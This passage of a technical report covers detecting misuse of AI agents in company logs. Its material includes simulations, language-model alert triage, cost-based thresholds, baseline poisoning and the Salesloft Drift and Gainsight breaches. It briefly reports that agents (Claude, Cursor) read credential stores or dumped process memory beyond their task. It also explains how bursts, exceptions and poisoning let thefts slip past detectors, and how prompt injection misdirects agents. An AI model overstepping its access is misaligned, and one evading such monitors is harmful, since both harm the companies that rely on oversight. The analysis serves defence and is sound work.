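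The discount for frequent rules could reduce alerts about AI agents, but it could also make thieves harder to detect. Suppose that a rule with a score of 0.9 fires twice a day across a company. Its weight is 0.9 / 1.2 = 0.75. If 500 agents together trigger it another 100 times a day, its weight falls to 0.9 / 11.2, or about 0.08. Fusion soon stops raising alerts about the agents because of that rule, but the rule also counts for almost nothing when a thief triggers it.

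Canale reports this effect with new software. One of the baselines flags any program that has never run in the company before. In a test with many attacks by new malicious programs, fusion detected 70 per cent of them when employees installed no other new software. When employees installed 300 harmless new programs each working day, it detected 5 per cent. A separate classifier that examined the program files detected 95 per cent in the same conditions, with 1.6 false positives a day. Its false positives rose to 57 a day when the harmless programs came from development tools missing from its training data.

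Fusion might also flag agents that a single test would not. A large search can combine a new folder, a new application, an unusual hour and a high volume within a few minutes, and all four signals would count against the same account. The simulation contains no such sessions, so it cannot show whether this effect would outweigh the discount.

### Attacks that came later

Companies tune their detectors on attacks they already know. To test how well that prepares them for other attacks, Canale wrote 16 of the attack types before he finalised the rules and exceptions, and 10 afterwards.

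| System | Recall on the 16 earlier types | Recall on the 10 later types |
|---|---|---|
| Rules with exceptions | 0.85 | 0.22 |
| Rarity-weighted fusion, with exceptions | 0.90 | 0.22 |
| Graph fusion, with exceptions | 0.97 | 0.30 |

Canale concludes that tuned detectors lose about two thirds of their recall on attacks that were not considered during tuning. The size of the drop is partly due to the choice of attacks. Three of the later types were the bulk transfers that no baseline covered at the time. Three more, including the journey from Zurich to São Paulo, were almost undetectable without the sequence model, which none of these systems used. Even a perfectly tuned system with the same detectors would probably have missed most cases of those six types. The experiment shows that these systems lacked the right detectors for the new attacks, but not how much of the loss the exceptions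 caused.

The 71 per cent for graph fusion averages very good results on familiar attacks with poor results on new ones. An attack that misuses an AI agent would probably be like the new ones, because few companies have examples of such attacks to tune a detector with.

### Asking a language model to read the alerts

If analysts can read only a few alerts, software could assess the rest, as Intezer's platform does. In Canale's version, a language model receives an alert, up to 25 of the events behind it, and facts such as the person's job, usual hours and whether they are on call. It classifies the activity as malicious, benign or in need of review. The system closes the alert if the classification is benign and the model's stated confidence is at least 0.7.

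Canale tried this on a two-day run with 73 scored attacks. Without the exceptions, rarity-weighted fusion detected 39 of them and raised 32.7 false positives a day.

| Triage | False positives a day | Detected attacks lost (of 39) | Share of all attacks that reached an analyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 0 | 53% |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 2.7 | 17 | 30% |
| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 12 | 37% |

Both models removed about 90 per cent of the false positives. They also closed every alert on 31 to 44 per cent of the detected attacks, so those attacks disappeared from the analysts' queue. When flash-lite was not given the facts about people and services, the share of all attacks that survived its triage fell from 30 to 21 per cent, with no reduction in false positives. For the engineer's alert, a model would also need the fact that somebody had asked for a supplier search.

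A stricter policy protected more attacks from being dismissed by the model. It sent every alert with a risk of 0.9 or more straight to an analyst, and let the model close other alerts only when its confidence was at least 0.9. Rare and severe signals also bypassed the model. Canale put this policy behind graph fusion with exceptions and tested it on three runs with 209 attacks. The detectors found 127 of them, and 102 of those reached analysts regardless of the model's output. Gemini 4 dismissed none of the other 25 and cut false positives from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. On three new runs, it dismissed 4 of 23.

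The policy could not recover attacks that the detectors had missed. In the first three runs, the complete system found 113 of the 128 attacks of familiar types but only 14 of the 81 attacks of later types.

Canale also fine-tuned a smaller model, with 4 billion parameters, on labelled alerts that left out the ten later attack types. The model wrongly closed 36 per cent of alerts about those types after one pass through the examples, and 13 per cent after a second. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, made the one-pass model worse in all six attempts, raising the share wrongly closed to between 43 and 86 per cent.

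The scoring may explain why. The model gained 1 point for closing a false alarm and lost 1 for closing an attack. It gained 0.5 for sending an attack to review and nothing for sending a false alarm there. If an alert has a probability p of being an attack, the expected scores are:

closing: (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p

review: 0.5p

Closing an alert scores higher whenever p, the probability that it is an attack, is below 0.4. A model trained this way could close an alert it rated 30 per cent likely to be an attack, which few security teams would want. Canale treats this as a hypothesis, because a larger penalty for closing attacks helped in one attempt but not in another.

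A separate experiment found a similar weakness in language-model triage. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, replayed four days of recorded computer and network activity and gave a language model 1,247 of the resulting alerts, 225 of them from attacks. The model could search the surrounding logs before deciding. They tested five common ways to organise its work, including one in which it reviewed its own answer, and each missed at least 40.4 per cent of the attack alerts.

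The models often treated an empty search as evidence that nothing was wrong. One design dismissed 98.6 per cent of attack alerts when none of its searches returned records, and 30.3 per cent when at least one did. Self-review corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 correct ones wrong.

Tsegai and colleagues then split the work between several model instances. One proposes a decision, another challenges it without seeing the first's reasoning, and a third decides or asks for more evidence. The third needs stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to pass it on. This design missed 3.1 per cent of attack alerts and sent 18.4 per cent of all alerts to analysts. Since 18 per cent of all alerts were real and the design missed few of them, nearly all the alerts it passed on were real.

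However, the attack alerts in this sample were easy to separate from the benign ones, because two web-server rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the benign alerts. A filter that passed on every alert from those two rules and dismissed the rest would have missed 2.2 per cent of attacks, with no false positives. The test therefore shows that the common designs handled evidence badly, but it hardly tests whether the new design can tell a harmless alert from a dangerous one under the same rule, which is the problem an authorised agent creates. The alerts also came from fixed rules, and the model was GPT-4.1, which dates from April 2025.

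### Results outside the simulated company

Canale's simulation makes detection easier in some ways. Every system keeps a log, and every event has the identifiers needed to connect it with others, except in experiments that remove them. The simulated people also behave far more alike than real employees do. When he made their activity more unequal, the ranking of the main systems stayed the same. But the 12-hour learning period puts the baselines at a disadvantage, because a product such as Sentinel needs at least a week of data. Some of the 317 false positives may have come from habits that the baselines had not had time to learn.

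The number of attacks is also unrealistically high, at about 35 a day for 200 people. With graph fusion, analysts would find about 25 of them a day, along with ten false positives. In a company with one attack every ten days, analysts with the same recall and the same daily number of false positives would find one attack about every 14 days, among about 140 false positives.

Baselines did better on CERT r4.2, a dataset in which another research group simulated about 1,000 employees and 70 insider attacks over 17 months. After 30 days of learning, the baselines found 89 per cent of the attacks with 291 false positives a day, and 53 per cent within a budget of ten. In Canale's own simulation, they had found only 7 per cent within the budget. Graph fusion found 47 per cent of the CERT attacks with 5.4 false positives a day, slightly fewer than baselines alone found within the budget. How well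 a baseline ranks its alerts seems to depend heavily on the company and the attacks, and perhaps on how long the baseline has to learn.

Real logs gave the worst results. The Los Alamos National Laboratory (LANL) has published 58 days of sign-in records from its network, about 1.05 billion events. They include activity by a red team, specialists who attack a network to test it. After seven days of learning, Canale's baselines detected 37 per cent of the 169 red-team cases but raised 32,000 false positives a day. With a budget of ten or even 100 alerts, they detected none of the cases.

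Most of those false positives came from the novelty test. The red team's sign-ins were often the first by a given user on a given machine, but so were millions of legitimate ones. Rarity-weighted fusion discounted the novelty signal almost to zero and found nothing either. The only version of the system that succeeded within the budget used a neural network that had learned which accounts usually connect to which machines. It raised one correct alert, which covered 19 of the 169 cases, along with 7.5 false positives a day.

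Canale attributes the failure to the data, because LANL has only one kind of log and no tables linking accounts to people and devices. A company with fuller records might do better, but the experiment cannot show by how much. The LANL user accounts also include automated activity, and on most days a typical account signed in to six or more machines. In these respects, they resemble a login shared by a person and an agent more than the simulated employees do, although the records date from 2015 and contain no AI agents.

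## What does loosening the detector let through?

Security teams that receive more false alarms than they can examine usually loosen the detector. They raise its threshold, exempt the accounts or programs that cause most of the false alarms, or let it learn that the new activity is normal. Each change also makes attacks easier to miss, so the team has to decide how many missed attacks it will accept in exchange for fewer alerts to examine.

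### When an alert is worth its cost

Let q be the probability that some activity is an attack, C_F the cost of a false alarm and C_M the cost of a miss. Raising an alert has an expected cost of (1 − q)C_F, since the effort is wasted if the activity is legitimate. Staying silent has an expected cost of qC_M. The alert is cheaper when:

q > C_F / (C_F + C_M)

In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) derived a general form of this rule, in which correct decisions can also have costs. He pointed out that a bank can be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate, because fraud would cost it much more than an annoyed customer. In *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026) applied the rule to security alerts. If a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9 per cent.

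The probability of theft that justifies a response depends on the response. Suppose checking a note about the engineer's account takes £30 of an analyst's time, and a theft would cost the company £30,000. The note is worth sending if the probability of theft is above 30/30,030, or about 0.1 per cent. Blocking the account interrupts the engineer's work as well as the agent's, which costs, say, £600, so the threshold for a block is 600/30,600, or about 2 per cent. At a probability of 1 per cent, the system should alert an analyst and leave the agent running.

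That comparison assumes the analyst reads the note in time. If the 4,000 files are gone in ten minutes and an analyst who opens the note an hour later can prevent only a tenth of the loss, the note's threshold rises to 30/3,030, or about 1 per cent.

Agents change q without changing either cost. Say the company used to see two bursts a month of 4,000 files each, and one in ten was a theft, which justified both the note and the block. The company then adopts agents, which add 400 legitimate bursts a month, while thefts stay at 0.2 a month. The probability that a burst is a theft falls to about 0.05 per cent, which is too low even for a note. Checking every burst would cost about £12,000 a month, while ignoring them all would cost £6,000 in expected losses. Loosening the detector is cheaper, but the company then misses every theft that only this alert would have revealed.

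The £6,000 figure is also based on the assumption that thieves don't react. *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments* (2016) presents an algorithm that allows for attackers who do. For each limit on the damage an attack can do, the algorithm finds the thresholds that minimise the total cost of false positives and threshold changes. The defender then picks the limit with the smallest sum of that cost and the damage from the attacker's best response. By this reasoning, the engineer's company should judge a looser setting by the largest theft it would allow, not by the average of past thefts.

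The rule also requires a real probability, and a z-score is not one. Chowdhury and Tanvir therefore calibrate their scores first, so that about 10 per cent of the alerts with a score of 0.1 are real attacks. In their test, which used recorded network traffic and involved no analysts, a cost-based threshold led to much lower losses than passing on only alerts with an uncalibrated score of at least 0.7. That result is unsurprising, because they measured losses with the same ten-to-one costs that they used to set the threshold.

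Calibration on test data can also mislead when attacks are rarer in practice. Elkan's paper gives a correction, which is easiest to read in terms of odds. If attacks make up a share b of the test data and b′ of a company's real activity, then:

real odds = test odds × [b′ / (1 − b′)] / [b / (1 − b)]

Suppose half of the test records are attacks, but only one in 1,000 records at the company is. A score of 0.9 then means the odds of an attack are 9 to 1 in the test but about 0.009 to 1 at the company, which is a probability of about 0.9 per cent. This correction assumes that legitimate activity looks the same in both places, which stops being true when a company adopts agents.

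### How an agent's bursts hide a theft

A baseline can become looser without anyone changing a setting. Take again the shared account that opens 40 files on most days and 4,000 when the agent runs, this time with three runs in 30 days. The mean is still 436, and the standard deviation is:

σ = (4,000 − 40) × √(0.1 × 0.9) = 1,188

The agent's next burst has a z-score of (4,000 − 436) / 1,188 = 3.0, barely enough for an alert at the usual threshold of three. A thief who copies 3,000 files scores (3,000 − 436) / 1,188 = 2.2 and triggers no alert, although 61 files were enough to trigger one before the agent arrived.

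The same thing happens with bursts of any size. Let an account open a files on ordinary days and b files on a share p of days. Then:

μ = a + p(b − a)

σ = (b − a)√(p(1 − p))

z = (b − μ) / σ = (1 − p)(b − a) / [(b − a)√(p(1 − p))] = √((1 − p) / p)

The size of the burst, b − a, cancels out of the score. An agent that runs on one day in ten scores 3.0 whether it reads 400 files or 4 million. A larger burst still helps the thief, because it widens the range the detector treats as normal.

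| Days with a 4,000-file burst, out of 30 | z-score of the next burst | Files in a day needed for a z-score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.4 | 2,300 |
| 2 | 3.7 | 3,270 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 4,000 |
| 6 | 2.0 | 5,580 |
| 15 | 1.0 | 7,960 |

One run of the agent raises the alert threshold from 61 files to about 2,300. If the agent runs six times a month, a thief could, without triggering an alert, take more files in a day than the agent has ever read.

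Real histories have more than two values, but a one-sided form of Chebyshev's inequality sets a similar limit. At most 1/(1 + k²) of the days in any history can be k or more standard deviations above its mean, which is one day in ten for k = 3. If the agent's runs are all about the same size and occur on more than a tenth of the days, they cannot keep triggering the alert.

A logarithmic scale does not change the agent's z-score, since the history still has only two values, but it does change how many files a thief can take without triggering an alert. After one burst in 30 days, the alert level is about 560 files instead of 2,300, but after six bursts it is about 25,000.

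A baseline can avoid the problem by replacing the mean with the median, and the standard deviation with the median distance from the median, suitably scaled. Three unusual days in 30 hardly affect these two numbers, which stay close to 40 and 7 files. The theft of 3,000 files therefore has a score in the hundreds and triggers an alert.

Every run of the agent also triggers an alert, which adds up to three false alerts a month for one engineer and 50 a day for a company with 500 such engineers, five times the daily budget of ten. The median also keeps bursts out of the baseline only while they occur on fewer than half of the days. If the agent runs on more than half, the median jumps to 4,000.

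The choice of average therefore determines which mistake the detector makes. If the detector only counts the files opened each day, it cannot flag the theft of 3,000 files without also flagging the agent's 4,000.

### What each adjustment hides

Administrators have five common ways to reduce the number of alerts from a detector. Adjusting thresholds, adjusting look-back periods and relearning apply mainly to learned baselines, in UEBA or in DLP products that score behaviour. Exceptions can also be added to fixed rules.

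| Adjustment | False alarms it removes | Attacks it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Higher threshold | Busy human days first, agents' bursts last | Any theft below the new level, often on every account |
| Exception for the agent's account | All those about that account | Misuse of the account by a thief or through planted instructions |
| Exception for the agent's program | Endpoint alerts about the program, on every machine | Harmful commands and programs that the agent starts |
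| Longer look-back | Tasks that recur every few months | An intruder's use of anything the account touched long ago |
| Automatic relearning | Whatever repeats often enough | An attack that has become part of the history |

Raising the alert threshold is poorly suited to agents. Moving it from three standard deviations to ten delays the alert about the agent by only seconds, so it mainly silences alerts about people's busiest days. A threshold high enough to allow the agent's normal activity would also let a thief copy almost 4,000 files a day without triggering an alert. If the company uses one threshold for everybody, the thief could do this even from the account of an employee who has never used an agent.

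If the agent has its own account, an exception for that account is more precise. It leaves the engineer's baseline unchanged and stops the alerts about the agent, but it also stops alerts about anyone who steals the agent's token. An attacker who uses prompt injection may not need the token, because instructions planted in an email or a web page can misdirect the agent itself. If the agent shares the engineer's login, the exception also stops alerts about a thief who has the engineer's password.

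The company can limit the damage by switching off only the volume test for that account. An unfamiliar network address or a new destination for data would still raise an alert. Canale could count the attacks that exceptions hid in his simulation, but a real company doesn't know which attacks it has missed.

Exceptions for a program mostly apply to endpoint detection. Exempting a coding agent from every rule is riskier than exempting a signed installer from one ransomware rule, which loses little coverage. The agent's job is to run other programs, and the exception may extend to those. Fishbein mentions a publicly documented supply-chain attack in which malicious code ran freely because a coding agent's approval prompts were switched off. An exception for everything the agent starts could also have removed the endpoint alerts about that code.

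A longer look-back, meant to reduce volume alerts, can bring them back until the agent has been in use for months. Suppose the engineer's agent has run three times, all in the past month. Measured over 30 days, the next burst scores 3.0. Over 180 days, the same three runs fall on only one day in 60, and the next burst scores 7.7.

A longer memory makes the novelty test raise fewer alerts. With a 180-day memory, a folder that the agent opened once in January doesn't count as new in June, whoever opens it. Within a few months, an agent that searches widely could make nearly everything the account is allowed to read look familiar. The novelty test would then do little to detect an intruder who browses the same archive.

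Automatic relearning can loosen the detector without anyone deciding to, as it did when three bursts moved the engineer's alert level to 4,000 files. An auditor can find an exception in a list of settings and ask who added it and why. A baseline that has absorbed three months of agent activity leaves no such entry, so the company may not realise that its detector has become less sensitive.

### When somebody corrupts the baseline on purpose

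The agent's bursts distort the baseline by accident, but an attacker with lasting access could try to distort it deliberately, which researchers call poisoning. Any system that learns from unreviewed activity is at risk, because the attacker supplies some of the examples it learns from. How serious the risk is depends on how long the attacker has had access, how much of the history is the attacker's activity, and how far a single day can shift the baseline.

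Designers can limit the effect by capping any one day's influence on the baseline, comparing the current baseline with an older copy, or setting an absolute limit that learning cannot raise. They can also keep flagged activity out of the history until an analyst has cleared it.

That last precaution causes problems with agents. If nobody has time to clear the alerts, the agent's runs never enter the history and the detector flags them indefinitely. If analysts clear the alerts in bulk, any theft among them enters the history as normal activity. Agents also make gradual changes harder to notice, because their legitimate activity already varies widely from week to week.

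### The Salesloft Drift thefts

The thefts of August 2025 show what an attacker can do with access that a company has already approved. Salesloft's chat agent, Drift, answered visitors on customers' websites and had a standing connection to those customers' Salesforce records. According to the news site The Record, investigators found that the intruder was in a Salesloft GitHub account from March to June. The intruder later took the customers' connection tokens from Drift's cloud systems.

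Larsen and colleagues date the exports from Salesforce to between 8 and 18 August. They believe the intruder mainly wanted credentials and searched the stolen data for passwords and cloud keys. The intruder deleted the query jobs afterwards, but the logs survived. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled Drift's tokens on 20 August.

*The impact of the Salesloft Drift breach on Cloudflare and our customers* (Cloudflare, 2025) gives an unusually detailed timeline. Times are in UTC.

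| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 August, 22:14 | The intruder logs in with Drift's credential and lists the types of record |
| 13 August, 19:33 | The intruder examines how support cases are stored and runs a broad query |
| 14 August | The intruder counts accounts, contacts and users, and studies how staff handle cases |
| 16 August, 19:28 | After almost two days without activity, the intruder counts the cases |
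| 17 August, 11:11:23 | The intruder logs in from a new address |
| 17 August, 11:11:56 to 11:15:18 | The intruder exports the text of the support cases |
| 17 August, 11:15:42 | The intruder deletes the export job |
| 23 August | Salesforce and Salesloft notify Cloudflare |

Cloudflare began responding when it received that notification, six days after the export. Its staff then reconstructed the theft from leftover logs and found 104 of Cloudflare's own access tokens in the stolen text. Cloudflare does not describe any earlier internal alert, or say whether it had a learned baseline for the Drift account. Endpoint detection on its computers would have recorded nothing, because the intruder connected directly to Salesforce.

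The activity broadly resembled an authorised agent's, with short periods of intense work, long silences and one very large read, all through an approved connection. A volume baseline might have flagged the export if Drift normally read a few records at a time, but an exception for the account would have suppressed that alert.

Even a prompt alert about the export would have been little use to an analyst, because the last login came 33 seconds before the export started and less than four minutes before it ended. An automatic block might still have stopped it, so the decision rule needs a separate threshold for each response. An alert about the first login would have given Cloudflare more than four days to respond.

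Whether a detector would have noticed that first login depends on its features. The intruder first connected from an address in Amazon's cloud, where Drift's own systems also ran. A detector that compared only internet providers might have found nothing new until the final login, which came from DigitalOcean. One that compared exact addresses could have raised the alert on 12 August, if Drift normally connected from a stable set of addresses. Cloudflare now advises companies to watch for large exports and logins from unfamiliar locations, but warns that logs of traffic between two outside suppliers can be hard to obtain.

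Other companies also learned of the thefts from outside. The software company Tanium said it had been "recently notified" that attackers had its Drift credentials, according to Cyber Daily. The security company UpGuard writes that Salesforce detected the suspicious activity first and told another customer, Rubrik, on 22 August. Salesforce was better placed to notice a pattern because it could observe the same application at hundreds of customers, while each customer had only its own records.

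Okta, which sells identity software, also used Drift but lost no data. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* explains that Salesforce rejected the stolen token because the connection came from an unauthorised address. Okta found the failed attempts when it searched its logs after hearing about the compromise. A fixed restriction therefore protected Okta, not a learned baseline. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) adds that such restrictions help detection, because unusual access is easier to spot when a machine normally connects from a stable location. Okta has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the failed attempts support it.

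These accounts are a skewed sample because companies publish them after a breach, and a company whose baseline caught the intruder on the first day may have had nothing to disclose. The accounts also don't show that loosened detectors caused the losses, since neither Cloudflare nor Google reports that anyone had exempted Drift from monitoring.

### Other misuse of approved access

A similar theft came to light three months later. Gainsight makes software for managing customer relationships that also connects to Salesforce. According to Recorded Future's *The Salesforce-Gainsight Security Incident*, Salesforce detected suspicious calls on 19 November 2025 that came through Gainsight's applications from addresses outside the approved list. The evidence was again the address, checked against a fixed list, and not an unusual volume of data.

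Detection still took time. FINRA, the body that oversees US brokerage firms, told its members to search their logs from 23 October, a date almost four weeks before Salesforce noticed. It told them to look for bulk exports, unfamiliar addresses and unexpected client names. One of those names, "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher/1.0", had already appeared in the Drift thefts, so a fixed rule written in August could have caught any intruder who used it again. A learned baseline would have needed a history for the Gainsight account instead of the name.

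The case also shows that what a detector can catch depends on whose logs it reads. Krempges (2025) reports in *Salesforce Security Advisory FAQs* that Mandiant, a security firm hired by Gainsight, found no evidence of an active intruder in the logs of Gainsight's main product. Gainsight told customers to rely on Salesforce's logs instead, because those recorded the sign-in attempts and data requests made through its application. A detector with a baseline built on Gainsight's logs would probably have found nothing unusual.

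In another case, the approved access led further into a company's systems. The security company Trend Micro traces a breach at the hosting company Vercel to malware that infected a supplier, Context.ai, around February 2026. The attackers used Context.ai's Google Workspace tokens to reach Vercel's internal systems and exposed settings from a limited number of customer projects. Vercel disclosed the breach in April.

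Of these cases, the theft of $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance most resembles the misuse of a company's own AI agent. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, reports that attackers infected an engineer's computer in June. Binance detected this, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned who his colleagues were. In September they approached another engineer with a fake job offer, and later persuaded him to download a coding test that contained malware.

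On 20 October, the attackers used that engineer's computer and an internal AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later they ran a malicious script with stolen credentials and, within four minutes, emptied five wallets of one currency. The only detection Constantin reports before the theft is the one in June, which concerned malware, not the AI tool.

Constantin does not explain how the tool worked, so it may not have been an agent, meaning a model that chooses actions in a loop. If it was, an exception for its account or program could have hidden the most useful warning, nine days before the money left. A volume baseline might not have helped either, because taking over two computers need not involve much data.

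### Rules that should keep firing

Sophos argues that some endpoint rules should keep raising alerts about agents because the activity is risky whether a person or an agent starts it. In one of its examples, Claude closed several browser processes, ran a script that read the browser's saved data, and listed the entries in the Windows credential store. Sophos considers this enough to justify a call from an analyst, even without evidence of an attacker.

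Fishbein describes a similar case involving the Cursor code editor. Its agent, probably while trying to fix a bug, copied the memory of a running process with a technique that attackers use to steal passwords. This is dangerous even when no attacker is present, because the copy may contain secrets that someone else could later read.

The decision rule can account for this. Let h be the expected harm from the activity when there is no attacker, and assume that an alert would prevent it. Staying silent now costs qC_M + (1 − q)h, while raising an alert still costs (1 − q)C_F. If h is greater than C_F, the alert is worth raising at any q, including zero. With the £30 note, an exposed password file that causes an average loss of £50 would justify an alert even if the company were certain that its own agent had created the file.

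This argument is weaker when the alerts repeat. If the same agent exposes the same passwords every morning, the analyst learns nothing new from the hundredth alert, and a team that closes such alerts out of habit may also close the one that a thief causes. It is better to change what the agent does. The company could give it a browser profile with no saved passwords, or run it in an isolated environment, as Fishbein suggests. The rule could then stay in force for everyone and would seldom fire on the agent.

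Sophos's argument fits fixed endpoint rules better than learned baselines. Decrypting a password store is dangerous every time, but the engineer's account is meant for opening project files, and 4,000 legitimate reads aren't harmful just because they are unusual. The argument does extend to data where bulk access is itself dangerous. A hospital, for example, may want an alert whenever a person or an agent opens 4,000 patient records in ten minutes, even if it has happened many times before.

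## Do baselines built for agents work better?

A company could leave the engineer's baseline alone and give the agent a separate account with its own baseline. Specialists disagree about how much this would help because they disagree about how regular an agent's behaviour is.

One view is that software behaves more predictably than people. *Detecting AI agents and non-human identities in Microsoft Sentinel* (Marcel_Graewer, 2026), a post on Microsoft's community forum, argues that service principals have "stable, boring network behavior". An employee may sign in from home, an office and a hotel in the same week, whereas a program usually connects from the same few servers. A sign-in from a new address is therefore better evidence of a stolen credential when the account belongs to a program.

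The opposing view is that an agent chooses its own steps, so its past activity predicts little. Exabeam's *Agent Behavior Analytics*, a white paper about the company's own product, explains that an agent adapts to what it finds, and that two runs of the same workflow can produce completely different actions. Exabeam uses this to argue for learned baselines over fixed rules, but it also counts against baselines, because one run is a poor guide to the next if the two have little in common.

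Both views can be right about the same agent, because one is about where it connects from and the other is about what it does. The engineer's agent might always run on the same server but rarely open the same set of files twice.

The agent's job also matters. Call the sequence of tools that an agent uses in one run its path. After n runs, the Good–Turing estimate gives the probability that the next run will follow a path nobody has seen before:

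P(new path) ≈ n₁ / n

where n₁ is the number of paths that have occurred exactly once. Suppose an invoice-processing agent has completed 1,000 runs and only five paths occurred once. The next run has about a 0.5 per cent chance of being new. For an open-ended assistant with 600 such paths, the chance is 60 per cent. At 200 runs a day, a novelty test on paths would raise about one false alert a day for the invoice agent and 120 for the assistant.

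These figures are invented, but a company could calculate the real ones from its own logs before buying anything. The estimate assumes that future runs resemble past ones, so a new model or set of tools would make it unreliable.

### What an agent baseline records

An agent baseline treats the agent as a separate entity and adds features that would make little sense for a person. The table shows how steady each feature is likely to be, based on expectation rather than measurement.

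| Feature | Fixed workflow | Open-ended assistant | Misuse it could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source address | Steady | Steady if it runs on company servers | Use of a stolen token elsewhere |
| Tools called | Steady | Varied, with occasional additions | Planted instructions that call for an unusual tool |
| Order of calls | Steady | Often new | A skipped check |
| Data reached | Narrow | Depends on the request | A search of unrelated folders |
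| Person served | A known group | A known group | Requests from somebody who has never used the agent |

Exabeam gives an example of how the order of an agent's actions can help detect anomalies. An agent that reviews code should analyse a proposed change before approving it, so an approval without any analysis is suspicious. Exabeam says it is still building this detection.

An agent with several credentials is hard to treat as one entity. In another of Exabeam's examples, the same agent appears as "API_KEY_12345" in a code repository, "svc-agent-bot" in a database and an ordinary email address when it sends messages. A detector that cannot link these three identities builds three baselines, none of which includes a complete run.

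Designers must also choose whose history to use as the baseline. Suppose 50 engineers share one agent account. For each engineer, the agent reads an average of 1,200 files a day, with a standard deviation of 1,400. If their requests are independent, the account's daily total has a mean of 60,000 and a standard deviation of 1,400 × √50, or about 9,900. That is about 16.5 per cent of the mean, compared with 117 per cent for a single engineer, so the account's activity looks much steadier than each engineer's.

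This steadiness has a cost. If a thief uses one engineer's login to make the agent read an extra 12,000 files on an otherwise average day, the z-scores are:

for the whole account: 12,000 / 9,900 ≈ 1.2

for that engineer's use of the agent: 12,000 / 1,400 ≈ 8.6

Only the second comparison raises an alert, and it requires log entries that name the person the agent is serving. By contrast, a tampered tool that makes the agent read 700 extra files for every engineer can raise an alert only at the account level. Each engineer's z-score is then only 0.5, but the account's is 35,000 / 9,900, or about 3.5. This is a reason to compare activity at several levels, although each added test can also raise false alerts.

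### What the products cover

Microsoft has extended its Insider Risk Management product to agents, and *Insider risk management for agents* describes indicators and a risk score made specifically for them. Administrators can tune or delete the automatic policy for Copilot Studio and Foundry agents, which is separate from the policy for people who use AI in risky ways. The agent policy uses set thresholds, so it does not need a learned history of each agent. Microsoft scheduled general release for May 2026, after a preview that began in December 2025.

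Microsoft's *Configure agent-specific risk detection controls*, a training page, tells administrators to add agent instances to a policy explicitly, as they would add users, because agents do not inherit coverage from broader policies. An instance outside any policy produces no risk signal, even if it sends data out of the company. If the instance is in a policy, exfiltration is one of the events that trigger risk scoring.

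As with people's accounts, a burst of reading might therefore go unscored, whether the agent or a thief did it. If the agent used the engineer's login, there would be no agent instance to add.

Sentinel's coverage depends partly on the agent's age. Marcel_Graewer explains that Entra, Microsoft's identity service, now offers an "Agent ID", and that a related product automatically learns a baseline for agents that have one. Older agents that run as ordinary service principals do not get this baseline. Sentinel can monitor their sign-ins only after an administrator turns on the relevant logs, which Entra does not send by default.

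For these older agents, the post includes a query that applies the novelty test to network addresses, with a 14-day look-back. Marcel_Graewer suggests comparing network operators instead if an agent's cloud addresses change often. This would reduce false alarms but could miss an intruder in the same cloud, as in the Drift thefts. The post reports no detection or false-positive rates.

Exabeam divides agents into three tiers:

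| Tier | Examples | What Exabeam models |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots outside the company's systems | ChatGPT, Gemini | The user's behaviour towards the chatbot |
| Agents that work across company systems | Claude Code, custom agents | The agent's activity, as far as its credentials can be linked |
| "Digital workers" with their own user accounts | Devin, OpenClaw | The account, with the same rules as for a person |

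Exabeam's tests look for a user's first call to an agent's tool, unusual numbers of AI requests from a user or the whole organisation, and unusual use of tokens, the units of text that models process. It considers most of these signals weak individually and groups them into cases, much as fusion did in Canale's simulation.

Most Exabeam baselines need about 14 days of activity, though some rules need 7 or 28. Until then, rules that depend on a baseline don't trigger. Marcel_Graewer warns that his query, by contrast, flags new service principals on first use. For a short-lived agent, Exabeam's approach therefore avoids false alarms but can miss attacks. Exabeam acknowledges this gap and says that linking several credentials to one agent is still a research problem.

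Exabeam claims "high-confidence detection" for digital workers but gives no detection or false-positive rate. It illustrates the claim with an invented case in which an insider reconfigures a support-ticket agent to send customer data outside the company. The agent makes more database queries, reads fields it has never used and contacts a new destination. These changes would stand out because answering tickets is a narrow job. New folders and large reads would be much less informative for the engineer's agent. Exabeam's product chief also told BetaNews, in *Exabeam delivers greater insight into behavior of AI agents*, that the company was the first to apply UEBA to agents, but this doesn't show that its detection is accurate.

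### How TraceAegis learns normal paths

Academic researchers have published the error figures that the vendors leave out. Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *TraceAegis*, describe a detector that learns an agent's normal tool calls from gateway logs, which record each tool's input, output and position in the sequence. It does not need the agent's prompts or internal reasoning. A path P counts as normal only if it passes two checks:

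Normal(P) = Struc(P) ∧ Sem(P)

Struc checks whether the tools appear in a familiar structure, and Sem checks whether the steps make sense together.

One of the test agents directs patients to hospital departments. It fetches a list of symptom keywords, uses another tool to find suitable departments for the patient, and then collects a checklist from each. For a patient with ankle pain and psychological distress, it may contact orthopaedics and psychiatry in either order. Both orders occur in normal runs, so TraceAegis places the two departments on the same level and ignores their order.

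It then splits each path into units that contain one tool from each level. A visit to both departments becomes two units, one ending in orthopaedics and the other in psychiatry. This leaves far fewer patterns to learn. The agent has 18 departments, so a patient who needs three of them could produce any of 18 × 17 × 16 = 4,896 sequences, but there are only 18 units. The Good–Turing estimate depends on the number of patterns that occur only once, and splitting the paths makes that number much smaller.

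Next, a language model turns the units into rules. If past runs sent patients with knee pain and arm pain to orthopaedics, the rule lists both symptoms as reasons for an orthopaedic referral. TraceAegis first checks each new run for unfamiliar units. If it finds none, a language model compares the run's details with the rules. This second check should catch a referral to psychiatry for back pain, which the first would miss.

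The splitting also discards repetition, so an agent that calls the same file reader 4,000 times produces the same structural unit as one that calls it once. TraceAegis would therefore probably not flag the engineer's agent for volume alone, but it could also miss a thief who used the usual tools to take far more data than usual.

### How many anomalies it found

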